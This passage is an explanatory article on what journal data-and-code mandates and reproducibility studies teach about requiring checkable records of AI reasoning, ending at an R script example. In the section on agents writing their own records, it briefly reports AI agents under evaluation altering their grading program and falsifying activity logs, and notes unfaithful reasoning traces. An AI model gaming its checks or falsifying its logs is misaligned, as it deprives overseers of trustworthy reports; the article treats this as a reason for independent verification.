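# What journal data and code mandates teach about requiring checkable AI reasoning

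## What is a checkable artifact, and why look to journals for lessons about AI?

Many academic journals accept a quantitative article only if its authors also supply the data and code behind it. This is a mandate, a rule that requires people to supply certain files or records as a condition of publication or, in other settings, of funding or lawful use. An artifact here means any file or record supplied with a claim so that others can check it. In 1933, Ragnar Frisch announced in the first issue of the economics journal *Econometrica* that it would as a rule publish the raw data behind its articles. The American Economic Association has required authors to post data and code since 2005, and since 2018 it has had a data editor who enforces the policy. Researchers have measured how many authors comply with such mandates, whether the code runs, and whether the published numbers can be reproduced.

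Those measurements now matter outside the journals because AI systems produce conclusions faster than people can examine them. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, count 719, while DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 722. About 42% of the main results came with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Human referees cannot read that many manuscripts in any reasonable time. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes the same imbalance across research in general and calls the backlog of unresolved claims "verification debt". It adds that polish, once a rough sign of care, is now a much weaker one because good prose, figures and citations take almost no effort to generate.

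Several bodies have responded with rules or proposed norms about supporting records. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they used and to provide formal proofs where feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, to log the agents' inputs, actions, outputs and written reasoning. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act goes further and legally requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging. Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports that this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It also notes that Article 12 does not specify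 which records would settle any particular claim. Journals faced the same problem early, since an author can satisfy a demand for "data and code" with files that nobody can use to check anything.

### One table, one data file, one script

Suppose an economist reports that a job-training programme raised wages by 8%. The evidence is a regression table, the output of a statistical procedure that compares trainees' wages with those of similar workers who had no training. The economist produced the table with a script, a short program that reads a data file with one row per worker, drops unusable rows and computes the 8%.

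The data file and the script are artifacts. Computer scientists use the word a little more widely. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, applies it to any digital object that authors create for a study or generate by doing it. The economist's two files, deposited together with instructions, form a replication package. The instructions are usually in a text file named README. The Social Science Data Editors' *template README* calls for the data sources, the computing power and software needed, and the steps to reproduce the results. ZBW's *The Significance and Components of README Files* adds a map from code to outputs, so that readers can find the lines that produce a given table. If the wage data belong to a tax office and cannot go into the package, the article needs a data availability statement, a sentence or two on whether and where others can get them.

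A reader can now put three different questions to the 8%.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines computational reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, steps, code and conditions of analysis. For the 8% figure, this means that the same script, run on the same data file, gives 8% again. Most readers treat this as a formality. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* that even sceptical readers ordinarily assume that authors ran the analysis they describe and copied its results correctly.

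The economist's result is robust if it survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, such as leaving out part-time workers or measuring hourly instead of monthly pay. It is replicable if it appears again in new data, such as data from a fresh group of trainees in another year. Reproducibility, robustness and replicability don't always go together. For example, a script that counts some trainees twice by mistake will print 8% every time anyone runs it, so the result is reproducible but wrong.

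Until 2020, the computing society ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" in the opposite senses from most of science. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, so computing papers from before the change may use each word for what the other means now. It would therefore help to define both terms in any rule about AI records.

An artifact is checkable when an outsider can obtain it, understand it and test it against the claim with reasonable effort. How much effort is reasonable is debatable. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, strictly requires that verifying a claim take far less effort than producing it, and a system fails if the reviewer has to re-run experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs. Social scientists have accepted much more work. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science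 research* (2026), teams of researchers reworked 110 recent articles, spending an average of 13 working days on each. The time varied widely and included robustness tests as well as re-running the code. DeMillo and Lipton raise the strongest objection about effort, arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that the attention available for this is strictly limited. Their objection applies well beyond mathematics, because a mandate can fill an archive with files that nobody opens.

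### Five stages at which checking can fail

Someone who wants to check the wage study has to get through five stages, and can get stuck at any of them.

1. The artifact is supplied. The economist deposits the data file and the script, or at least sends them when a reader asks.
2. It is complete. A script that also reads a file of regional prices is useless without that file. So is a package that omits a step the economist did by hand in a spreadsheet.
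3. It runs, or a person can read it. The script may halt because a software library has changed since, or because it looks for a folder that exists only on the economist's laptop.
4. Its output matches the claim. The script may run to the end and print 6% where the article has 8%.
5. The claim is correct. Script and article may agree on 8% although the training did nothing, because ambitious workers, whose pay was going to rise anyway, were the ones who signed up.

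Later sections take the stages in this order. A failure at an early stage prevents anyone from checking the later ones. If a script is missing, nobody can tell whether it would have printed the right number. Published reproducibility rates therefore need careful reading, because they can measure different things. Reiss, Adler and colleagues note in *Improving computational reproducibility in the social sciences* that the lowest rates count an article without available code and data as a failure, whereas the highest come from journals that make sharing compulsory.

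The badges that computing conferences print on papers have similar levels. According to sysartifacts' *Badges*, one badge certifies that the artifacts are in a public archive, and another that they are documented, complete and working. A third certifies that other people have obtained the main results with them, but no badge certifies that the conclusion is true.

AI-generated results pass through the same stages, but a different stage can be the hard one. Eigner and colleagues separate the claim (what the author states), the artifact (what the computer runs) and the verdict (what the checking tool reports), and they stress that a verdict concerns the artifact alone. They tried their checking tools on the statement that the largest value of the function *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, about 0.3679. Lean refuted the statement when 0.37 was treated as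 exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded, and only the person who made the claim can settle which was meant. In the wage study, matching the output to the claim is almost clerical, since anyone can compare the printed 8% with the script's. When an AI system has translated a claim from ordinary language into code or formal mathematics, the matching takes judgement, and the artifact can pass a technical check even if the translation is wrong.

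### What could count as an artifact of AI reasoning

A reasoning artifact is an artifact that records or supports how an AI system reached a conclusion. Six kinds come up repeatedly in the proposals:

- Code and data: the programs behind an AI system's result and the files they ran on, just as in the wage study.
- Formal proof: a mathematical argument in a language that a program such as Lean can check step by step.
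- Structured claims: short statements in fixed fields, such as "risk is within the limit", that a checker can test one at a time.
- Reasoning trace: the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
- Agent log: a record of the actions an AI agent took and the responses it received.
- Decision record: a short record, kept during the work, of who or what made each choice, and why.

The distinctions between them are loose in practice. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use the term "reasoning artifact" only for structured claims with a short explanatory text attached. The "decision journals" in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) combine reasoning traces, inputs, actions and human approvals in one file. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for a much smaller record for banks, hospitals and ministries of who acted on the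 model's output, who could have overruled it, and what happened.

These artifacts differ greatly as evidence, as an OpenAI release from the summer of 2026 shows. The company published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that they came with a paper, Lean versions of the results, and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the model generated the arguments, while staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Anyone with the Lean files can run them, but without the traces an outsider has nothing to compare the reconstruction with. Publishing the traces would have helped only partly, because a trace is most useful when it is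 faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude that models' explanations are not reliably faithful and that traces are usually too long for humans to review.

### How far the comparison with journals goes

Economists and AI developers both know more about their work than the people checking it, and both have to put in the effort to document it. An economist knows which rows of data the script dropped and why. Tidying the files takes days, and most of the benefit goes to strangers, some of whom are looking for mistakes.

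Bańka and Chudziak offer a simple mathematical model of this situation for AI agents, and it fits authors about as well. Let *V* be what a producer gains if a bad claim gets through, *L* what the producer loses if a checker catches it, and *p* the chance of getting caught. Misreporting then yields (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. If a misleading artifact takes as much effort to prepare as an honest one, honesty is the better choice once *p* reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). A checker therefore has to catch half of all bad claims if the loss equals the gain, but only one in ten if the loss is nine times the gain. If honest documentation takes more effort than the misleading kind, the chance of detection has to be higher still. If nobody enforces a mandate, *p* stays near zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

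In the model, the producer cheats on purpose, but most problems with replication packages are more mundane. Reiss and colleagues attribute many failures to routine omissions that researchers may not recognise as problems, such as an unlabelled data file. Penalties do little to prevent mistakes that researchers don't notice. Templates, checklists and a second person who tries to run the code look more promising. AI could have an advantage over human researchers here, since software can draft a README or find a broken file path with very little effort.

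The comparison is weaker on leverage. Authors want to publish, so a journal editor can withhold acceptance until their data and code are in order. An AI company can announce a result or sell a product without anyone's permission. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* complains that results reach the public through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. Pressure to comply with a rule for AI would therefore have to come from a regulator, a court or a customer.

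A mandate for checkable AI reasoning would also have to deal with machines that write their own records. Economists write their own replication packages too, but anyone with the data can run the script and check the result, whereas nobody can re-run an email that an agent has sent. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such message in the chat window. The mail gateway shows that the message went out, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the approvals that count, has no approval on file. With the agent's log alone, an auditor could have mistaken the confirmation for an approval. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 real agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. The lessons from journals should therefore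 apply best to code and formal proofs, which an outsider can run again, and less well to logs and traces, which need a second record from a different source.

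## How many authors comply when a journal requires data and code?

Compliance depends heavily on what the journal requires. Most authors never send their files if readers have to ask for them. Most do deposit the files if the journal requires it before publication, but many deposits lack something a reader needs. Some journals require only a data availability statement, and more authors write one than share their data as they said they would.

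### When readers have to ask

In February 2011 the journal *Science* adopted a policy on data and code. The Cato Institute's *Reinforcing Reproducibility* quotes the policy's rule that all code used to create or analyse data "must also be available to any reader". Authors could post their files with the article or share them on request.

*An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (Stodden et al., 2018) tested the policy on a random sample of 204 articles published after it took effect. Data and code for 24 of them had already been posted. For the other 180, a student emailed the authors, who did not know the request was part of a study. *Replicability or reproducibility?* (Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol, 2018) reports that 26% never answered, and others asked for reasons, made promises they did not keep or pointed back to the article's supplement.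 The Scientist's *How to Fix Science's Code Problem* adds that some refused to give code to a stranger. Many preferred not to share, and one explained that the code was "not written with an eye towards distributing for other people to use".

Sixty-five authors sent files and 24 had already posted theirs, so Stodden and colleagues had files for 89 articles, or 44% of the sample. They estimate that they could reproduce the findings of 26% of the full sample. They did not get files for 56% of the articles, and the files for the remaining 18% were not good enough to reproduce the findings. They judged the policy better than none but insufficient.

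Most authors who had stated in their articles that they would share data on request did not do so when Gabelica and colleagues (2022) wrote to them, though a personal promise might seem more binding than a journal's general rule. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 102 successes in 1,540 of these requests, or 7%. The review pools 105 earlier studies of medical and health research, and this is by far the largest test of private requests it lists.

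In the smaller tests, requests to authors who had offered their data succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the study, compared with 0% to 30% for authors who had made no statement. An offer therefore seems to make sharing more likely, at least in some fields. For journals that oblige authors to share on request, Hamilton and colleagues estimate a success rate of 21%, based on three small studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 47%. FHI 360's *Is the evidence we use in international development verifiable?* describes requests for the data and code behind 109 evaluations of development programmes. For 59 of these, the authors refused, including some who had promised the files in print and some whose journals required them.

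Some rules for AI records would also let a company keep its agent logs and hand them over only on request. An outside researcher would then be in much the same position as the student who wrote to the *Science* authors. A regulator with the legal power to demand the logs would be in a stronger position, but the journal studies offer no evidence on how much stronger.

### When authors only have to make a statement

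A data availability statement is quick to write and can be wrong. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, sampled 160 of the journal's research articles from 2009 to 2015. Three contained their data in the article itself. Fifty of the other 157 stated that their data were available. Of these, 12 relied on public datasets, and the data for the remaining 38 had to be requested. The researchers obtained the data for one of the 12 and six of the 38.

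The same gap exists across medicine as a whole. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that 8% of medical articles from 2016 to 2021 included a statement that their data were public, but researchers who checked could confirm it for only 2% of articles. For code, the stated and confirmed rates were both below 0.5%. The share of articles stating that their data were public rose from about 4% in 2014 to 9% in 2020, but the review found no clear rise in actual sharing over those years.

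A policy change at the journal *Ecology Letters* shows how much a compliance rate depends on the wording of the rule. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, obtained the journal's submission records for two three-month periods. In 2021, authors had to include a statement that either linked to their data or promised a link on acceptance. Of 201 submissions, 67% complied, but only 17% contained a link. By late 2023, authors had to link to both data and code when they first submitted, and 43% of 291 submissions had a working link. Compliance was lower under the stricter rule, but a larger share of submissions had a link. (Nobody checked that all the files were there, so the share with complete data and code may be lower than 43%.) If a rule only required AI developers to declare that they keep logs, most would probably comply, but few logs would be open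 to inspection.

### When authors must deposit the files

The psychology journal *Cognition* made open data compulsory for articles submitted from 1 March 2015. Before publication, authors had to put their data in the journal's online supplement or a suitable archive, in a form others could reuse. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) examined 591 articles, 417 from before the policy and 174 from after it.

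The share of articles stating that data were available rose from 25% before the policy to 78% afterwards. The researchers then checked the files and counted a dataset as reusable if it could be downloaded, contained individual participants' results for every measure in the article, and had labels or notes that made it understandable. Of the datasets declared available, 22% were reusable before the policy and 62% afterwards. Among all articles, including those with no availability statement, the share with reusable data rose from 6% to 49%.

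Although the policy was compulsory, more than a fifth of the later articles had no statement, and over a third of the datasets that did exist were not reusable. All but four of the 240 datasets opened. The problem was usually missing data or unexplained labels, so checking that a link works would have caught almost none of these failures. Compliance improved over time. Towards the end of the study, nearly all articles had a statement, and about three quarters had reusable data.

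For the last step, the team took 35 articles with reusable data and tried to recalculate 1,324 of their published numbers. They succeeded without help for 11 articles and with the original authors' help for another 11. In the remaining 13, at least one number stayed more than 10% off even with the authors' help. The team failed to reproduce 64 numbers in all, about 5% of the total, but saw no clear sign that these failures seriously affected any article's conclusions. They needed the authors' help because the articles and data files left out details of the analysis that only the authors could supply. Scripts might have filled some of these gaps, but only 18 articles in the whole study came with any.

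*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, a biology journal, has had a mandate since about 2017, and its editorial office sends back submissions that lack the required information. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues found that 96% of 2,000 research submissions with data appeared to provide a link or supplementary files. This figure overstates how readily authors comply, because the records leave out earlier attempts that the office had returned. But it does indicate how much compliance a journal can get by refusing to process incomplete submissions.

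### How the pattern varies across fields

Hamilton and colleagues also sorted medical articles by the journal's policy. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Journal's data policy | Authors state that data are public | Researchers confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% (0–59%) | 4% (0–95%) |
| Encourages sharing | 17% (0–62%) | 8% (0–48%) |
| Requires sharing | 65% (36–88%) | 33% (5–69%) |

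The intervals are very wide because each estimate comes from only two to six studies, and the review rates just eight of its 105 studies as having a low risk of bias. The best estimate is that a third of authors comply with a medical journal's mandate, but rates at individual journals ranged from 0% to 100%.

The type of data accounts for some of this variation. *Rates and predictors of data and code sharing*, the earlier version of the review by Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, gives separate figures for genetic sequences and for systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. For sequences, actual sharing was 46% with no policy and 67% under a mandate. For systematic reviews, it was 0% with no policy, 1% with encouragement and 28% under a mandate, although those figures come from a single study. A mandate may add less where researchers already habitually share their files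 and have an obvious place to put them. AI agent logs look more like systematic reviews, since developers have no established custom of publishing them.

Ivimey-Cook and colleagues read the policies of 275 ecology and evolution journals and found that 38% required data and 27% required code. In *Code-sharing policies are associated with increased reproducibility potential of ecological findings*, Sánchez-Tójar, Bezine and colleagues (2025) compared 314 articles from 12 journals without a code policy with 346 articles from 14 journals that had one, all published between 2015 and 2019. Authors shared code for 4.8% of the articles in journals without a policy and 27% in journals with one. They shared both code and data, which are needed to re-run an analysis, for 2.5% of articles in journals without a policy and only 20.8% in journals with one. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution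 and abundance papers* found both for 28% of a later sample, covering 2018 to 2022.

Medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease, are closer to AI. Papers on these models often follow a reporting checklist called TRIPOD. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, used a language model to go through 3,967 articles that cite TRIPOD or its 2024 update for AI. They classed 12.2% as sharing code, rising to 15.8% among articles from 2025. Some of these articles only described code in an appendix or linked to archives that the team's software could not open. The team downloaded code for 380 articles, just under 10% of the total. Of these repositories, 80% had a README file, but only 22% specified which versions of other software the code needed.

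### Did the policies cause the difference?

The studies of *Cognition* and *Ecology Letters* compare each journal before and after a change, while the surveys of ecology, medicine and prediction models compare journals with each other. Neither design proves that a policy caused more sharing.

A before-and-after comparison can confuse the policy's effect with that of anything else that changed at the time. To reduce this problem, Hardwicke and colleagues fitted one trend to articles submitted before the policy and another to those submitted after it, and looked for a jump at the date of the change. An article submitted just after the policy began was 1.53 times as likely to state that data were available as one submitted just before. This jump is much smaller than the threefold rise in the raw percentages, because statements were already becoming more common and the rise sped up afterwards.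 The researchers attribute most of this acceleration to the policy as well. However, a new editor-in-chief took over at about the same time, and the journal had announced the policy online three months early, so some authors could have prepared for it or hurried to submit before it began. At *Ecology Letters*, the two periods are two years apart and there is no comparison journal, so a general shift towards openness could explain more of the difference.

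Comparisons between journals have a different weakness, because journals with policies may attract authors who would have shared more anyway. *Toward Reproducible Computational Research* (Stodden, Guo and Ma, 2013) found that data and code policies were more likely at high-impact journals, whose articles other researchers cite most often, and at journals run by scientific societies. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* provides some evidence against this explanation. Authors in high-impact journals had 4.5 times the odds of sharing data, but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the journals' policies. That fits the idea that policy matters more than prestige, although the estimates were too imprecise to settle it.

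The ecology comparison also gives some evidence that journals with code policies don't simply attract more careful authors. Such authors should also have been more careful about things the policies did not stress, but software versions were missing from half of the articles in journals with a code policy, compared with 36% in the others. Together, the studies make it likely that mandates increase sharing, but nobody has assigned journals to policies at random, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

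### Why authors do not comply

Some authors may not realise what their journal requires. Christian, Gooch and colleagues (2020), in *Journal data policies*, looked for the policies of 51 journals whose editors had reported having one, and found 47. Of these, 14 described sharing as required in one place and only encouraged in another. Most authors in their survey said the policy was easy to understand, yet at 11 of the 34 journals with survey replies, no author reported a data requirement. Trained readers have difficulty too. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues had three people read each of their 275 policies, and all three agreed on when authors had to share data for only 26% of the policies.

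Authors seem to share more files when the request is clearer. The policy at *Proceedings B* covers data and code, but its submission form asked only about data. About 75% of submissions appeared to include data, and 33% appeared to include code. Similarly, the TRIPOD update for AI has an item on code, which the original checklist lacks. Among 2025 articles, Sounack and colleagues found code sharing in 30% of those citing the update and 12% of those citing the original. Part of that difference may arise because researchers who build AI models are more used to publishing code.

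Timing is another plausible reason, since an editor has little leverage once an article is in print. The low success of requests at *Science* and the much higher rates at *Cognition* fit this explanation, but the two journals differ in field as well as policy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. Demands during peer review are still unusual. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues found that at most 23% of ecology and evolution journals required data at that stage, or 11% on a stricter reading of one publisher's ambiguous wording.

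Among recent articles, far more have no link to data or code than have a broken one. Sounack and colleagues could not open 38 of 447 links, mostly because the authors had kept the archive private or mistyped the address. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that data and code for older articles are likely to be harder to get, because researchers change jobs, hard drives fail and email addresses stop working.

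Privacy law is a more serious obstacle, at least for data. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that researchers with human participants were 56% less likely to share data than those without. But many researchers do not share even without that obstacle. For *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026) asked 1,206 authors of articles that used the European Social Survey for their code and any additional materials, such as data from other sources. They told them they did not need the survey data, which anyone can download. After up to three reminders, about 35% had shared their code. At *Cognition*, where most research involves people, the editors could not recall any author asking for an exemption.

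Authors may also worry that a stranger will find mistakes. Krafczyk, Stodden and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Assessing the Availability of Source Code in Computational Physics*. They emailed authors from the *Journal of Computational Physics*, which encourages sharing without requiring it, and told about half of them, chosen at random, that the request was part of a replication study. Of those who were told, 54% replied, compared with 72% of the rest. The difference in sharing was much smaller, 15% against 20%, and could be due to chance. Most of the extra replies from the group that wasn't told were refusals or contained no files. With about 150 authors in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on sharing.

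The effort of preparing files probably matters more, though the evidence is indirect. Authors told Christian and colleagues that labelling and tidying data for strangers takes much more work than keeping it for their own use. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* describes a database conference where only 25% to 30% of authors volunteered their experiments for a full test of reproducibility. At another venue in the same field, which only asked authors to make code and data available, more than 65% did so. These were different groups of authors, so effort may not be the only reason for the gap.

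One journal editor told Christian and colleagues that some datasets the journal had accepted were "not in very good shape", and that volunteer editors and reviewers did not always take the time to check them. Checking properly would require more staff and money.

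## How often does shared code reproduce the published results?

When authors share both data and code, skilled analysts can usually reproduce the published results, at least approximately, though they often have to repair something first. Without repairs, about three quarters of shared code files stop with an error when run automatically, and in one large study almost nine in ten did. Published reproduction rates range from below 20% to above 90%, depending largely on what researchers count.

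### A test of 600 social science articles

Miske and colleagues published the broadest test so far in *Nature* in April 2026. They randomly sampled 600 articles published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals in economics, psychology, education, sociology and neighbouring fields. They searched the text, supplements, online archives and authors' websites for each article's data and code, and emailed the authors about anything missing. They obtained the authors' data for 144 articles, or 24%. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that 20% came with both data and code. For 38 more articles, the team could get the original sources, such as census files, and rebuild the dataset from the article's description.

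Analysts tested 143 of these 182 datasets. They repeated the calculations behind 551 claims and compared their results with the published ones. A claim counted as precisely reproduced if all its statistics matched. It counted as approximately reproduced if effects were within 15% of the original and p-values (which indicate how easily chance alone could have produced a result) were within 0.05. Each article was scored by the share of its claims that were reproduced, so one with three of four claims reproduced counted as 0.75 of an article. The analysts reproduced 76.6 articles (54%) precisely and 105.0 (73%) at least approximately.

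The rates depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with.

| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| Dataset rebuilt from original sources | 38% | 11% |

The top and bottom rows come from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The middle row comes from the study's accepted manuscript, in which Miske and colleagues also give slightly lower figures for the top row (88% and 75%). The middle row, for data without code, is based on only about 22 articles, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

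Analysts who have the data but no code must work out from the article's text which rows the authors dropped and how they built each variable. Those who rebuild the dataset have to guess at more steps, and when their numbers differ from the published ones, they may have guessed wrong. Authors who share code may also have kept tidier files to begin with, which could explain some of the gap. The study can't separate these explanations.

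According to the manuscript, analysts could reproduce the findings of 63% of the articles with data and code by doing little more than running the code. The other successful reproductions took more work. Where several teams had tested the same claim, Miske and colleagues chose between the outcomes using rules that deliberately favoured success, so the reported rates are, if anything, slightly too high.

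### Two success rates from one study

Analysts reproduced 105 articles, which is 73% of the 143 they tested but only 17.5% of the 600 in the sample. The 73% measures how often the published numbers come out again once a reader has the data, so it is the better guide to how accurately authors report their own analyses. The 17.5% is better for judging how much of the literature a reader can check, because it is the share of all sampled articles that an outside team confirmed with the effort it put in.

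Of the other 495 articles, only 38 were tested and failed. The team had no data for 418, and for the remaining 39 it had data that the analysts did not assess. If those 39 had done as well as the tested articles, the overall figure would have been about 22%.

An article can be accurate even if its data are lost, so the 17.5% does not mean that more than four fifths of the articles are wrong. The 73% may also not hold for the articles that nobody could test, because the tested articles came disproportionately from political science and economics, whose journals were more likely to require sharing. In the manuscript's figures, authors' data were available for 54% of political science articles and 39% of economics articles, but only 3% of education articles.

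Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, surveyed 560 publications on how people and animals learn from each other. They estimated a 96% chance of reproducing the published results once they had recovered data they could use and understand. Across all the publications, the estimated chance of both recovering the data and reproducing the results was 23%, mainly because data were missing or incomplete. The chance of recovering data halved with every six years since publication.

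A report on AI records would need to give both the share of examined records that support the developer's claims and the share of all claims confirmed. Suppose an auditor finds that 90% of the agent logs it examined support the developer's claims. If the developer supplied logs for only one claim in five, the auditor has confirmed 18% of all the claims.

### Why rates in economics run from 14% to over 85%

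Estimates of reproducibility in economics vary widely. *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis* (Brodeur, Sung and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Chang and Li, by Gertler and colleagues, and by Wood and colleagues, which found that between 14% and 43% of published studies were reproducible. It contrasts these with the 110-article project *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, which found a rate of over 85% but drew mostly on journals that check the code themselves.

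One estimate is that users could reproduce all the key results they examined for about 30% of economics articles. It comes from 411 reproductions on the Social Science Reproduction Platform, a website where students and researchers record their attempts in a standard format. Users grade individual results, such as a table or figure, from 1 to 10. A 1 means that there are no data or code, a 5 means that the user could regenerate the result from the analysis data (the processed file used in the final calculation), and a 10 means that the user could regenerate it from the raw data (the files as the authors first obtained them). For 14% of the articles, all the key results examined could be regenerated from the raw data. For another 16%, they could be regenerated only from the analysis data.

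Reproduction rates can double when teams start from the final dataset instead of the raw data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 reports by independent teams on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in the journal *Psychological Science*. The teams could fully reproduce 58% from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Final datasets were fully available for 75% of the articles, while raw data were fully available for only 46%, as were the scripts that clean them. Many authors had shared the last step of their analysis but not the earlier ones, in which they exclude participants and construct variables. An AI developer could similarly share the script that calculates a test score, but not the one that selected which test runs to include.

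The reproduction rate also depends on the unit counted. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues count an article as reproducible only if all the key results examined can be reproduced, whereas Miske and colleagues give partial credit. In their own verdicts, the analysts in the *Nature* study reported reproducing 81% of the claims but only 62% of the articles.

Studies also differ in how articles are chosen and how much effort goes into reproducing them. Miske and colleagues sampled at random, but users of the platform pick their own articles, which tend to be more recent and more often cited than economics articles in general. If such articles are easier to reproduce, the 30% is too optimistic. One user may spend a few hours on the main results, while another spends several days on the whole article. So the gap between 14% and 85% does not measure progress over time or the effect of any one policy.

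### Running thousands of scripts automatically

Some teams have run large collections of shared code automatically instead of going through articles one by one. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, downloaded 2,109 replication packages containing code in R, a programming language for statistics. The packages came from Harvard Dataverse, an archive in which more than 80 journals have their own collections. The team ran each file on a fresh installation under three versions of R and counted it as a success if it finished under any of them.

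As deposited, 25% of the files finished running. The team then automatically removed references to folders on the author's computer, standardised the text encoding and installed missing add-on packages. After that, 40% finished.

The 25% figure leaves out half of the files. Of the 7,659 files the computer started, 3,829 reached the one-hour limit per file, and the researchers excluded them because they might have finished eventually. The 952 successes are 25% of the rest and 12% of the total. The computer also ran the files without information about their intended order, so some may have failed only because they needed the output of a script that had not yet run.

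Missing software is an obvious possible cause of failure, and Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) tried to remove it in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*. They took R projects from the Open Science Framework (OSF), another popular archive, used a program to infer which packages each script needed, and installed those packages before running the scripts. Only 119 of 460 scripts (26%) finished, and in 70% of the projects none did. That rate is close to the 25% at Harvard, but this doesn't prove that installing the packages was useless, because the two archives hold different material.

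Neither project measured how often the output matched the published results. Trisovic and colleagues compared only three packages with their articles and found mostly good agreement, but three is too few to give a rate. Matching is easier to test with Jupyter notebooks, which store code together with the output from the author's last run. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks and could install the declared software for 10,388 of them. Of these, 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the same output as before. That is 73% of the notebooks that ran without error, but only 8% of the 10,388.

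Pimentel and colleagues had earlier tested notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of which were unrelated to a published article. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* reports that 24% ran and 4% gave the same results. It adds that Pimentel's team ran the pieces of code in the order users had last run them, instead of from top to bottom, which could have changed some results.

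| Collection | Ran without error | Gave the same output |
|---|---|---|
| R files on Harvard Dataverse (Trisovic and colleagues) | 25% as deposited, 40% after clean-up | Not measured |
| R scripts on OSF (Saju and colleagues) | 26% | Not measured |
| Biomedical notebooks (Samuel and Mietchen) | 12% | 8% |
| Notebooks on GitHub (Pimentel and colleagues) | 24% | 4% |

For the notebooks, "the same output" means output that matches what is stored in the file. This is a weaker test than comparing it with the article, because the authors may have copied a number into the article wrongly or taken it from a different run.

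A person who follows the authors' instructions but repairs almost nothing does about as well as the computer. In *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, ecologists read the README files, pointed the scripts to the right folders and shortened very long calculations, but fixed no other errors. All the code ran for 36 of 133 articles, or 27%. That is 7% of the 497 articles in their survey, most of which lacked data or code. The ecologists had planned to compare the output with the published results, but didn't because all the code ran for so few articles.

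These rates are far below the 91% that Miske and colleagues' analysts achieved with data and code, probably mainly because those analysts could adapt the code. They could correct a path, find an old package or work out the order of the scripts, whereas the bulk tests stopped at the first error they couldn't handle. The bulk tests therefore measure how well files work as the authors left them. The *Nature* study measures how often the numbers are right after a competent person has got the files to work. If regulators intend to check AI artifacts by machine because there are too many for people to check, the lower rates are the better guide, and a rule would have to require files that run without help.

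### Why shared code fails

Saju and colleagues attribute 26% of the OSF script failures to a missing package, 19% to an invalid file or folder path, and 18% to an object or function that did not exist when the script called for it. These figures count only the first error in each script. In the biomedical notebooks, 6,588 runs failed because the computer could not find or load a piece of software, and 1,249 because it could not find or open a file. The ecologists found missing or misnamed files in 45 articles and outdated packages in 17. The mix of errors differs partly because the ecologists had already corrected the paths and could install packages by hand.

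The wage study from the beginning can show how such problems arise. Suppose the economist's script has these five lines:

```r
setwd("C:/Users/economist/wages")
library(dplyr)
workers <- read.csv("workers_clean.csv")
workers <- left_join(workers, read.csv("prices.csv"), by = "region")
summary(lm(log(wage / price) ~ trained, data = workers))
```

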